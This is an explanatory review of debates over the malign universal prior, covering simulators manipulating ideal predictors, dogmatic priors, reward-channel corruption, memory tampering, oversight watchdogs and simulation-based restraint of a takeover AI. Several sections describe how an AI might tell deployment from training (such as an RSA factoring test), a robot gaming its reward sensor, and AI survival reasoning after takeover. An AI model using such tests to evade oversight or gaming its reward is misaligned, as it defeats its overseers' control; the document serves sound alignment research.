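If the inhabitants of several Adversarias want different things, their efforts may cancel out. Xu suggests that a hundred equally powerful Adversarias could each act with a 1% chance, so that each gets a hundredth of the influence on average. Wyeth thinks coordination may be harder than this, because the inhabitants of one computable universe have trouble reasoning about other computable universes. Predictoria must also be computable, and preferably simple, and the agent in it must be able to guess what Adversaria's inhabitants want.

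Wyeth compares the argument to a Cartesian dualist's reasoning, "I think, therefore God exists." He no longer thinks the argument contains an obvious logical error, but he guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### Can the simulators know what their output does?

Michael Cohen objected to step 4, arguing that the simulators can't tell which parts of their world reach the output. The Turing machines he considers compute a universe on work tapes and have a write-only output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the simulators living in that universe never see it. And for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0. Taking control of a few special-looking places would therefore have no predictable effect on the output. Cohen added that if the simulators believe their universe keeps running only while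 its output is accurate, a deliberate false prediction could end their world.

Christiano replied that the true hypothesis has the same difficulty, because very few output rules read an ordinary camera on Earth. He suggested, for illustration, that 1 in 2^1000 do, while 1 in 2^600 read the most energetic events in a universe, which an advanced civilisation could arrange. The simulators would also use many channels at once. They only need to control a larger share of the possible channels than the camera occupies, and they can do this without knowing which one works. This seems a good reply to the objection that they would be acting blindly, since only relative weight matters. But the conclusion depends on Christiano's numbers, which are guesses.

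Cohen also objected that a short program could make the anthropic update directly, without a civilisation that could betray the user. He roughly estimated that this program would take 30 bits, while a civilisation that makes the same update and then betrays the user would take 96 bits, summed over the separate stages. Christiano thought that describing the universal prior inside itself would take more bits than describing a universe in which agents evolve.

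### An uncomputable target

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No computable program can run the universal prior, or simulate somebody who is running it, so it is unclear what the simulators are looking for in step 5. If the users have machines more powerful than any computer, the simulators can't simulate them, and so wouldn't know what to do with their influence over the universal prior. If the users have ordinary computers, they must be using some practical substitute for the prior, which the simulators could understand. But anyone designing a practical substitute would favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that has to evolve a whole civilisation before it can predict anything is extremely slow, so the simulators couldn't influence the substitute.

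A commenter replied that theorists idealise all the time, and that competent simulators would find a good enough approximation. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess which signals the government will trust, and exploit them, without building a copy of it.

nostalgebraist answered with a distinction from applied mathematics. In a regular problem, leaving out a tiny effect makes a tiny difference to the answer. In a singular problem, the answer is completely wrong without it. The thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing is an example, because the forces on the wing depend on it even though almost all the air is somewhere else. The malign prior might be a singular problem, since the prior contains simulators who approximate the prior, which contains simulators who approximate it more coarsely, and so on. A small error at the top might grow until nothing at the lower levels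 resembles the original.

The commenter thought the problem was probably regular. A chess program can play well even if it treats all moves beyond a certain depth as random. Similarly, a reflective oracle lets machines query it about machines like themselves. It answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Another commenter worried that simulators who relied on such an oracle could send only random noise. The reply was that if a simulator has 2^100 possible actions and only two are self-consistent, learning which two still conveys 99 bits.

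Nobody in the thread produced a formal model of simulators sending a message in this way, so the dispute remains open. The commenter pointed out that one could restate the argument for a finite set of programs that all halt, some of which contain clever agents. Everything in that version is computable. But a program in the set can't simulate the whole set, itself included, as fast as it runs, so the objection about speed still applies.

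### When predictions affect the world

John Wentworth's review of Xu's post starts from the universal prior's bound on prediction errors. In a computable world, this bound means that agents inside the prior can't keep lying without losing their weight. But the bound doesn't cover worlds that contain the predictor, because the predictor isn't computable, and neither is a world that depends on its output. For example, a forecast that the tomatoes will die if the vent opens affects the world by keeping the vent shut.

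Wentworth concludes that the universal prior is malign in certain environments. Theorists already knew that the prior handles such environments badly, so he expects that solving this more general problem will also solve the problem of malign agents.

A commenter objected that malign agents need only an important decision on which the user gets no feedback and the ability to recognise it. Wentworth liked this framing and added that the feedback can come before the decision, since developers who can tell which answers are correct can train the predictor on similar cases. The commenter replied that developers would also have to find the relevant cases, and would get no second chance if the system failed catastrophically on the first one they missed. The commenter still thought the malignity of the universal prior unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it requires a predictor much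 weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and developers have other reasons to avoid building one.

### Removing the bridge rule

Vanessa Kosoy, in another review of Xu's post, thinks the problem is not specific to the universal prior. She tells a story about wizards who summon a superintelligent being, the Holy One. It soon understands the world's physics but can't explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a drop of seawater. Then it works out that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this from the Holy One's point of view, and would store that point of view wherever in their universe is easiest to describe. The simulation hypothesis explains very well why the Holy One sees what it sees, though it explains nothing more about the physics.

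Any Cartesian agent has the Holy One's problem, because its hypotheses have to predict its own observations, which requires bridge rules. The simulators make their bridge rule short on purpose. Kosoy therefore expects the attack to work on any powerful Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations and can reason about other universes, including one that uses a speed prior or a neural network.

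Someone objected that no argument about other universes would persuade them to stab their family, and suggested that engineers might be able to make an AI stop and ask for help whenever an abstract argument conflicts with its ordinary motives. Kosoy replied that an AI which stopped for every small conflict would never do anything. Kosoy added that if the AI ignored small probabilities, it would ignore the true hypothesis, because the malign hypotheses would be astronomically more probable.

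Her solution is infra-Bayesian physicalism. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents whose hypotheses don't have to describe the world completely. In the physicalist version, hypotheses are about the physical world and the computations in it, and the agent evaluates whole policies without first identifying which observations are its own. The hypotheses then need no bridge rule, so the table loses its sensor row and the simulators lose the 130 bits they saved there. If the other rows stay as they are, the real hypothesis goes from 30 bits behind the simple Adversaria to 100 bits ahead.

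Kosoy said that this approach removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, though it doesn't eliminate them, and that safeguards such as confidence thresholds might then work. An agent that acts only on hypotheses with a probability of at least one in a billion, for example, needs the true hypothesis to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones. A commenter doubted that the approach was enough, because the simulators would still benefit from concentrating on decisions that give them influence. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one couldn't. If it did explain something, such as the exact value of a physical constant, she thought an agent would be right to take the simulators seriously.

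### Staged planets

Another possible fix is to have the predictor make the anthropic update itself. A naturalised inductor reasons as a physical object and considers which one it might be among all the inductors in the universe that have received the same input. The simulators would then no longer know anything about its situation that it had failed to take into account.

Jessica Taylor argues in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that this only changes the form of the attack. Aliens could guess the input, build many inductors that receive it, and follow it with bits they choose. As with Yudkowsky's million copies, a naturalised inductor should then expect to be one of theirs. Recognising simulations wouldn't help, because the aliens could use real planets, like Matolcsi's, as "zoos" where nanobots influence what the people say.

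A real Earth may still have more influence on the universe than any one zoo, so the inductor could give extra weight to places where decisions have large effects. But somebody would have to choose in advance how to measure the size of an effect. If the measure overrates some region of space, the aliens can let their zoos control that region. Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic about getting the measure right.

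One commenter thought no separate measure was needed, since an agent with the right goals already cares more about places where it has more influence. But if the agent learns those goals by watching a human teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can also corrupt its goals. The same commenter suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code in very few bits. "Find the place where this code runs" would then be a short bridge rule, and the real hypothesis would no longer need 300 bits to locate the sensor.

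### What the adversary has to know

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Taylor asks why an agent would listen to a simulated adversary. In the example, an agent that wants a rocket to reach Neptune can either think about rockets itself or simulate an alien civilisation and ask it for a design. The aliens may supply a working rocket that also carries robots serving the aliens' goals. But the agent is running the simulation, so it is strange that the aliens would know something about rockets that the agent doesn't.

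Her model uses a hash function, which scrambles a string so thoroughly that the only known way to find an input with a particular kind of output is to keep trying. A rocket design is a string of bits:

- The rocket works only if the hash of its design starts with 100 zeros.
- It is treacherous if the first bit of the design is 1.
- The agent wants a working rocket above all, and would rather it weren't treacherous.
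- The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one not.

The aliens send the treacherous design. The agent can instantly check that the design works, and can see that it is treacherous, but finding another working design would take about 2^100 attempts, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, so it builds the treacherous rocket. If the agent had known what the aliens knew, it would have ignored their message and built the safe rocket.

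This manipulation works only because the aliens have a fact that the agent can't compute. Taylor hopes for an algorithm that learns every fact computed inside it, so that no part has information that the whole lacks. Such an algorithm might be impossible if simulating agents with other goals is sometimes the most efficient way to find things out. A commenter suspected that it might be possible but slow, so engineers would have to choose between a fast predictor and one that agents within its hypotheses can't manipulate.

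### Choosing the machine

All the lengths so far depend on the universal machine, and its choice can matter more than anything in the table. Leike and Hutter prove that if ξ is a universal mixture, meaning a weighted average of all the environments AIXI considers, and ρ is any one of those environments, then

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture, for any fractions with q above zero and q + q′ at most 1. With q = 0.01 and q′ = 0.99, an agent can start out at least 99% certain of almost any computable story, including one about a demon, and its prior still counts as universal.

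This does limited damage to pure prediction. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that switching machines changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant. No such result holds for AIXI, because its actions determine what it observes.

Leike and Hutter show this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any computable policy, such as "never open the vent", and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. As long as the agent follows the policy, both assign the same probabilities to its observations, so no observation changes their relative weights, and the agent's confidence that it is in the constructed environment stays at 1/(1 + ε).

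If ε is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent is about 99% sure that opening the vent leads to permanent zero reward. Opening it can be worth at most 0.0099, so even if no simulator exists, the agent keeps the vent shut as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

Xu considers using the choice of machine as a defence against the simulators. If the user picked it by some precise detail of history, the simulators would have to reproduce that history to know which version of the prior they were trying to influence. This might make the attack impractical, unless they had enough computing power or could coordinate across versions. It would not fix a dogmatic prior. Leike's thesis also considers requiring that the chosen machine be easy to simulate on some reference machine, or the reverse, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter mention adding exploration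 to AIXI, so that it sometimes tries actions that look bad under its prior. A greenhouse program that did this would occasionally open the vent and find out whether the threat was real, but it would risk all the harm it had been threatened with.

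## Weighing evidence: what observations can and cannot settle

A prior that favours simulators would be less worrying if experience corrected it. In the comments under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, someone expected this to happen, since an agent that starts out wrong about which universe it is in should find out by living there. Someone else replied that no amount of observation would help, because a good simulation is indistinguishable from the original. Each was right about some simulations, as Bayes's rule shows when we write it in terms of odds:

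odds after o = odds before o × P(o | simulated) / P(o | real)

If both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the agent observes, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the greenhouse program starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulator when 1 to 1,000 would have been reasonable. After ten years of readings that are equally likely under both hypotheses, its odds are still wrong by a factor of a million. But an adversary who wants to influence the agent usually has to make something unusual happen eventually. The two hypotheses then predict different things, and the agent can learn from each occasion when nothing unusual happens.

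### Waiting for an intervention

Suppose the simulator would intervene with probability 0.1 at each important moment, such as a request for the door code, and that nothing of the kind ever happens in a real greenhouse. An uneventful moment then has a probability of 0.9 if the program is simulated and 1 if it isn't, so n of them in a row change odds of 1,000 to 1 into

1,000 × 0.9ⁿ to 1

After 66 uneventful moments, the odds that the greenhouse is real are about even, and after 132 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favor. The table shows how many uneventful moments it takes to reach even odds in this and other cases.

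| Chance of intervening at each moment | Starting at 1,000 to 1 | Starting at 1 billion to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 197 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 2,062 |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 20,713 |

The longer an agent goes without seeing an intervention, the less likely it is to be in a simulation whose operator intervenes regularly. If the prior odds of such a simulation are a million times higher, the agent only has to wait three times as long before it can consider the simulation unlikely. But if the operator intervenes a tenth as often, the wait is ten times longer. If the operator plans a single intervention on a date years away, seeing none before that date is no evidence against the simulation.

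Wei Dai described a way for simulators to keep the simulation hypothesis from losing weight as uneventful time passes. They stop each simulation some time after intervening in it and use the computing power to start a new one from the untouched history. Suppose they have 1,000 simulations and intervene in 10% of the quiet ones at each important moment. Without restarts, 900 quiet simulations remain after the first moment and 810 after the second. With restarts, there are 1,000 quiet simulations before every moment, so a program that has seen nothing unusual for ten years has learned nothing from that about whether it is simulated. Restarting requires an accurate record of the untouched history. A commenter pointed out that a civilisation in our future might have one, if it kept whatever we fed into the predictor.

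Wyeth answers that a complete hypothesis must also specify when the intervention happens. Restarting produces more simulations, but each still needs its own description, as the trillion replicas did. Very few moments have short descriptions. At most 1,023 can have one shorter than ten bits, because only 1,023 strings are that short. Wyeth counts a moment as important only if its description is short, so important moments must become rare as history goes on, and the agent should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation where somebody intervenes.

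He doesn't think this defeats the malign prior argument, because the descriptions get longer very slowly. Picking out one moment from a thousand takes about ten bits, and making the history a thousand times longer adds only about ten more. The agent may fear the simulators for many years, especially around important moments.

### Why threats outlast promises

An agent observes only what follows the actions it takes. Suppose the greenhouse program again assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulator, who has promised it a large reward for shutting the vent. A genuine simulator would deliver the reward nine times out of ten. If the program shuts the vent and no reward arrives, the odds fall to 100 to 1, because the probability of getting no reward is 0.1 if there is a simulator and 1 if there isn't. If the same thing happens twice more, the odds are even.

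Now suppose the simulator has threatened a disaster if the vent opens. The program keeps it shut and no disaster follows. Both hypotheses predicted this, so after ten thousand evenings of obedience the odds are still 1,000 to 1. An agent that expects to lose 10^10 units by opening the vent won't open it to test the threat. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior persists for the same reason.

The program can still learn from openings it didn't choose. If the vent jams open, or the engineers open it by hand, and nothing terrible happens, that refutes a threat that covered every opening, but not one that applies only when the program itself decides to open the vent. To refute that second threat during training, engineers have to make the program disobey and let it see the result.

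### A limit on total error

Solomonoff induction, which means prediction with the universal prior, has a guarantee that covers all its errors together. *From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, states it for a predictor that receives inputs and has to predict labels generated by some probabilistic program Q. The predictor's expected loss satisfies

total loss ≤ K(Q) + the loss that randomness in the labels makes unavoidable

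where K(Q) is the length of the shortest program for Q in bits. The cut-off version, which the commenters under Wyeth's post argued about, has the weaker guarantee described earlier: its loss is at most K(P*) bits more than that of any program P* in its set.

The cut-off version gives all its programs equal weight, but it still favours behaviour that a short program can produce. If the fixed length is 1,000 bits and P* needs only 100, the remaining 900 bits can be anything. At least 2^900 of the 2^1000 programs then behave like P*, so that behaviour gets at least 2^−100 of the total weight.

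Neither bound assumes that later inputs resemble earlier ones, so both hold when the engineers move the program from their software to a real greenhouse. The post derives a similar bound for neural networks, but only for an ideal learner that averages over all settings of a network instead of training one. If one setting in 2^100 behaves almost exactly like a good predictor, the learner's excess loss is at most 100 bits plus a small tolerance for each prediction.

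All these bounds limit the total error but not when the errors happen, as the critic in the 2025 thread objected. Suppose a malign program has 1,000 times the weight of the true one and agrees with it for ten years. Then someone claiming to be the owner asks for the door code, and the malign program confidently predicts that handing it over will be harmless. The weighted average of the two programs gives the truth a probability of only 1/1,001, a loss of about ten bits. If the agent hands over the code, the burglary that follows removes nearly all the malign program's weight. Ten bits is a tiny total for ten years, and thousands of harmless errors about humidity that added up to the same amount would satisfy the bound equally well.

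The critic also expected a learner to keep a predictor with goals if it found that predictor first and the predictor's prior was better. The bound is still useful for a task such as hourly temperature forecasts, where no single prediction matters much, but it is much less reassuring when everything depends on one answer.

### Tests an agent could run

An agent may also be able to test its surroundings without waiting for somebody to intervene. Some people hope to keep a powerful AI obedient by leaving it unsure whether it is still in training. A critic argues that the AI could notice differences between the real world and any simulation its developers could feasibly build. The real world would be the first environment it encounters that is large enough to explain where it and its operators came from. In the critic's view, the responses to the AI's actions would also be harder to fake. If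 it makes brilliant trades on a stock market, enormous numbers of people will respond, and simulating their intelligent responses is much harder than generating a billion unintelligent trades. The physics of the real world may also be simpler than the code of a game like Minecraft, which is full of arbitrary choices.

One of the critic's tests checks whether the computing power that seems to be available really exists. The AI uses it to factor a large number of the kind used in RSA encryption, which is the product of two primes. Finding the primes takes a huge amount of computation, but the AI can easily check the answer by multiplying them. Someone who only pretends to provide the computing power can't supply the primes, unless they chose the number and knew its factors beforehand.

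If the test succeeds with probability 0.99 in the real world and 0.001 in a simulation that has little computing power, success multiplies the odds of reality over that simulation by 990. Success hardly changes the odds of reality over a simulation run by something like Adversaria, because its inhabitants may have a universe of computing power and could factor the number themselves.

A simulator that can edit the AI's mind doesn't have to factor anything either, because it can insert a memory of the test succeeding. The AI could respond by using the primes in many of its other thoughts and actions, so that many of these would go wrong if the primes were false. The simulator would then have to find and fake every use. The critic doesn't think this is impossible, but suspects that anyone who understood an AI that well could build one that didn't need deceiving. The plan also requires the AI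 to know that somebody may be tampering with its mind, which gives it a reason to develop such defences.

### When the simulator writes the agent's memory

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring ask what an agent with unlimited computing power could detect if its memory were part of the environment. At every step in their model, the environment gives the agent a complete history of its actions and observations, and the agent acts as though this history were true.

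The agent has one way to check the history. It knows its own decision rule, so it can work out what it would have done at each point. If the history records that it opened the vent on a freezing night, but its rule would have kept the vent shut, the history is false.

An environment can avoid this check by deleting parts of the agent's memory. It lets the agent run for ten hours, erases the last five from its memory, changes the latest remaining observation and then repeats the procedure. The agent did choose all the actions that remain, so the history always looks right, however many hours are missing. Orseau and Ring point out that the environment may learn more from the agent than the agent can detect. The rival company, for example, could ask for the door code in a hundred different ways and delete every refusal from the agent's memory.

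A trustworthy clock would reveal the missing hours. But an environment could also invent a whole history of the right length, and Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that the agent's goal determines how often this can work:

- An agent that wants to predict accurately eventually becomes predictable itself, and so does a reward-seeking agent in some environments. The environment can then work out what the agent would have done in two different worlds, such as one where every reading was 0 and one where every reading was 1, and switch its memory between the two histories forever.
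- An agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment should be vulnerable only a finite number of times, because nobody can consistently predict its actions. If somebody could, two worlds might differ only in what follows the actions it never takes, and it would never find out which one it was in. Such an agent is known to find out eventually.

They admit a gap in the second argument, since an environment might produce a consistent false history by transforming the true one in some simple way.

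One commenter under Wyeth's post suggested encrypting an agent's thoughts, among other patches, to protect it from its surroundings. Orseau and Ring think encrypting the history could work at best in environments where the agent can write to its own memory. Acting at random can help more directly. They describe an environment that keeps returning the agent to the same memory and rewards it only for doing something different from its second action. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it never earns the reward. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin earns it half the time.

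An agent that knows its memory may be false has to estimate how likely each environment is to have produced that memory. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose

P(m) = Σ_q w_q × Σ_t γ_t / Γ

Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, and the second sum covers the steps t at which q would write memory m. The discount γ_t makes later steps count less, and Γ is the sum of all the discounts. Some discount is necessary because an environment could write the same memory infinitely often. But the agent's beliefs about its past depend partly on which discount its designers chose. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

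### When the reward may be false

An adversary can also falsify the agent's reward instead of its memory. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward for being in a situation from the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that it gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

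They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth. They prove that if any true reward could lie behind any observed one, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs every world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same thing. Over 100 steps, the agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100. Suppose the best policy in each world earns 100 and the worst earns 0. An agent that earns 80 in one world earns 20 in the other, where its regret is 80. No agent can earn more than 50 in both worlds, so its worst-case regret is at least 50, half the maximum. Similarly, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

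An agent can do better only with some assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made certain states safe, and that at most q of the other, risky states give false rewards. Even with these assumptions and an easy environment, a Bayesian agent that wants the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it can miss almost all the available reward. With ten risky states, its worst-case regret approaches 0.9 per step. This can happen because the robot receives information about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

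The agent therefore also needs "decoupled" feedback, which tells it about one state while it is in another. A human could evaluate a description of the shower, or the robot could read stories that show what people value. If the agent can observe every state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, it can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time. With q = 2, five states are enough, because at most two of the five reports are wrong and the others agree.

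A thief who has tampered with two of the greenhouse's five thermometers would lose this vote. But the rival company simulates the whole greenhouse, so it controls all five, and adding more wouldn't help. Everitt and colleagues accept that, without a limit on corruption, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. The program can't learn the value of q by counting votes, so that value has to come from somebody who knows how the readings reach the program.

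### How much evidence a watchdog needs

The watchdog in Christiano's Arbital essay, which asks a human about any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being a critical failure, can work without settling whether the agent is simulated. If only failures in the real world count, it asks whenever

P(real) × P(critical failure | real) > 0.000001

For an action that would certainly be disastrous in reality, the watchdog's P(real) only has to exceed one in a million. Christiano's figure of 20 coin flips comes from this threshold, because the probability of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million. Evidence that strong would move a watchdog at the threshold to roughly even odds. If the action has only a 1% chance of being disastrous, P(real) has to exceed one in 10,000, which corresponds to about 13 flips.

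The simple Adversaria in the earlier table had a lead of 30 bits, which would make the probability of reality about one in a billion. The watchdog would then stay silent even about a disaster that was certain to happen. But it needs only about ten bits of evidence for reality to reach its threshold. If the simulators intervene at a tenth of important moments, each uneventful one supplies about 0.15 bits, so the watchdog would start asking after about 66 of them. An agent that waited for even odds would need about 200.

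Christiano thought people could probably overcome the practical difficulties, though he was unsure. A watchdog that checks every action may use a lot of computing power. It is also unclear whether training can produce models with a significant chance of rejecting every feasible simulation attack.

The human's answers are also evidence. Suppose the watchdog asks the human about the request for the AI to run copies of itself, and the human refuses. Then the AI is not in a simulation where the human's stand-in approves every request. It could still be in one where the stand-in refuses this request and approves a later one.

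## Deciding how to act on the hypothesis

Christiano's watchdog will call a human even if it thinks it is almost certainly simulated, because it counts only failures in the real world. Other agents also care about what happens to them inside a simulation. So two agents can act in opposite ways even if they assign the same probability to being simulated.

Let s be an agent's probability that it is simulated, however it arrived at that figure, and suppose a simulator wants it to do something. If the agent is simulated, complying gains it r compared with refusing. If it isn't, complying loses it c. An agent that maximises its expected payoff complies when

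s × r > (1 − s) × c

At s = 0.999 and r = 1, the two sides are equal when c = 999. The greenhouse program would give up the door code if a burglary caused a loss of 900 units and keep it if the loss were 1,100.

If r is zero, as in the botanist's simulation, the agent can ignore the hypothesis even if its probability is 99.9%. Some people conclude that we should always act as if we were real, because our actions matter far more if we are. Matolcsi mentions this reasoning in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* but doesn't quite accept it, because the simulators' universe may be so much larger than ours that a tiny slice of it would be worth more than everything we can reach.

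Simulators may also want opposite things. If one kind has probability s₁ and rewards opening the vent with r₁, and another has probability s₂ and rewards shutting it with r₂, they affect the agent's choice only through the difference between s₁r₁ and s₂r₂. An agent with no idea what its simulators want may therefore act as if it had no simulators.

### Very large penalties

A large enough threat makes s × r enormous even if s is tiny, as with the demon in the LessWrong exchange. A universal prior doesn't prevent this, because very large numbers can have short descriptions.

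*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a survey of flaws that even a superintelligent system might have, discusses the related St Petersburg game. A pot starts at $2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, and the player takes the pot at the first tails. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, and so on. Each possible game length adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. An agent that values money linearly would pay any finite price to play, even though it is certain to win only a finite amount.

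An infinite series of demons could have the same effect. If the kth demon has probability 2^−k and threatens a loss of 2^k units if the program opens the vent, each demon adds one unit to the expected loss from opening it, and the total is infinite. If a second series threatens the same losses for keeping the vent shut, both options have infinite expected losses and the formula can't rank them.

A bounded utility function prevents this. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, r can't exceed 1, and a one-in-a-million chance of a demon can change a decision only when the options' expected payoffs otherwise differ by less than about a millionth.

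But a bound on rewards doesn't help an agent that is already nearly sure of being simulated. At s = 0.999, even with the largest possible loss, c = 1, any r above roughly 0.001, or a thousandth of the agent's maximum payoff, is enough to make it comply. This is why Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works on an agent with bounded rewards.

### Why causal decision theory does not protect an agent

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. Such an agent won't enter an acausal bargain, in which two parties who can't affect each other both do their part because each predicts that the other will. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* found this reassuring because the agent would only ever serve the universe it believed it was in.

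The reply was that simulators can change which universe that is. Suppose the agent can model alien civilisations accurately. It finds that they will run trillions of copies of it and reward those that obey, and that 99.9% of its copies are in these simulations. The agent has no interest in bargaining with anyone, but it now thinks it is probably in a simulation, where obedience would cause a reward, so it obeys. The two commenters disagreed about whether to call this acausal trade, but either way the aliens get what they want from the original as well as from the copies.

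Causal decision theory can give an unfamiliar answer even in Newcomb's problem, its best-known problem case. A reliable predictor offers an agent two closed boxes. Box B contains $1,000, and box A contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave box B behind. Casper explains that a causal decision theorist takes both boxes because doing so yields $1,000 more, whatever box A contains.

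But suppose the predictor predicts by running one exact copy of the agent, and the agent cares only about how much money the original gets. The agent has a 50% chance of being the copy, in which case leaving B behind causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in A, so leaving B is worth $500,000 in expectation. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 if the agent is the original, which is worth $500 in expectation. So the agent takes only A, for purely causal reasons. The possibility of being simulated helps the agent here, but an adversary who runs copies can use the same reasoning against it.

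### A policy of ignoring simulators

In the earlier case, the rival company runs 1,000 copies of the greenhouse program only if it expects them to give up the door code. Suppose each copy that refuses loses 1 unit and a real burglary causes a loss of 50. A program that expects to comply is almost certainly a copy, so complying avoids an expected loss of about 1 unit and adds an expected loss of about 0.05. It therefore complies. The original program reasons the same way, so it also gives up the code and the burglary happens.

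A program that was certain to refuse would do better, because the company would gain nothing by running it. The company might still run the copies, perhaps because it had misjudged the program. If the chance of this is ε, the policy of refusing loses 1,000ε units on average, while the policy of complying always loses 50. Refusing is better as long as ε is below 5%.

A causal decision theorist can't adopt this policy once the company's request has arrived, because refusing can no longer prevent it. Casper calls agents "updateful" if they choose what looks best in their current situation, and "updateless" if they choose what an earlier self would have wanted to commit to. He argues that training affects which kind an agent becomes. Many standard reinforcement learning methods credit an action only with the rewards that follow it, which produces updateful behaviour. Crediting each action with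 all the rewards in the episode, including earlier ones, would push the agent towards treating its policy as a single choice.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, the demon's proponent used the policy of refusing to define what makes a simulator malign. Let A be the agent, O its observations so far, and q the real world. M is another agent, which can exist in a much simpler world and has different goals. Let q_MA be the world in which M has decided to simulate all of A's observations in order to invade A's prior. M is then "malign with respect to A" if

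p(q | O) < p(q_MA | O)

Under this definition, the same M can be malign with respect to one agent and harmless to another, because M runs the simulation only if it expects to influence A. The proponent expressed this with a logical counterfactual about A's own reasoning. If A takes M's simulation into account, q_MA is as probable as it can be. If A doesn't, M has no reason to simulate A, and

p(q_MA | O, A ignores M) = 0 < p(q | O, A ignores M)

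The proponent compared this to Newcomb's problem, where an agent that reasons about its own predictability will think it very unlikely that the predictor expected it to take both boxes.

The probability is exactly zero only if M never misjudges A and has no other reason to simulate it. The definition also excludes some simulators that can influence A. It requires the simulated world to be more probable than the real one, but if r is 1,000 and c is 1, a probability of simulation just above 0.1% is enough to make A comply.

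The proponent's critic had warned that the agent's world model might itself be malign, but saw no way to choose a policy without consulting that model. An agent can't disregard the model because it believes its beliefs are "out to get" it, since that suspicion is also one of its beliefs. In the greenhouse example, the program has to estimate ε to judge whether refusing is wise. A malign hypothesis can predict that the company runs copies of every program, including those that refuse, and a program that trusts this prediction will comply.

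The objection seems right about an agent that has to choose the policy using a model that is already corrupt. It is weaker if the designers choose the policy in advance, using their own estimate of ε. Christiano suggests one way to do this, which is to have the AI predict a person who finds the whole subject ridiculous. But such an AI will ignore all simulators, including any who want it to behave well.

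### Using the hypothesis to restrain an AI

Some authors want a dangerous AI to take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. Nelson's 2007 promise was an early version of this plan. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes Bostrom's "anthropic capture", in which an AI might do whatever it expects its simulators to reward if it has modest, easily satisfied goals and thinks it may well be simulated.

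Casper compares this to an off-switch that the AI believes it can't stop anyone from pressing. Developers could encourage the belief by telling the AI that they simulated its predecessors before running any of them in the real world. He expects the belief to fade if no simulator ever intervenes. He adds that the AI's goals matter. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may risk acting as if it is real, because the real universe has enough matter to make far more of them. An AI whose utility approaches an upper limit gains little from the extra matter, so more of its expected utility depends on pleasing the simulators.

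Matolcsi's proposal is meant to work on both kinds of AI by asking very little of them. If humanity eventually builds a friendly superintelligence and spreads through space, it would simulate many societies in which an AI takes over. An AI that spares the humans on its simulated Earth, and modifies itself to leave them in peace for at least a billion years, gets ten real planets. One that harms them gets at most a server to run on. An AI that takes over in reality would give up one planet in case it is in a simulation.

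The table shows how probable simulation has to be for complying to be the better choice. It assumes that the AI could otherwise use 10^21 planets and that an "easily satisfied" AI gets utility n/(n + 1) from n planets, so ten planets give it 91% of the maximum.

| What the AI wants | What complying costs it if it is real | Odds of being simulated needed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| As many planets as possible | One planet | 1 to 10 |
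| As many planets as possible | A year's delay, or about 200 billion planets | 20 billion to 1 |
| As many planets as possible | Everything | 10^20 to 1 |
| Easily satisfied | One planet | About 1 to 10^42 |
| Easily satisfied | Everything | 1.1 to 1 |

The delay could be the main thing the AI loses by sparing humanity, because it might expand faster if it turned the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one five-billionth of the reachable universe moves permanently out of reach each year. If an AI cared about this loss, he would have a successful humanity give it much more than ten planets, which would still be a tiny share of what humanity had.

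He thinks humanity could ask for more from an AI that mainly wants to survive. In the simulations, such an AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans. It would have a 50% chance if it only left the humans alone, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. If the AI is 90% sure it is simulated, and would survive in reality whatever it did, its overall chances of survival are 100%, 55% and at most 32.5%.

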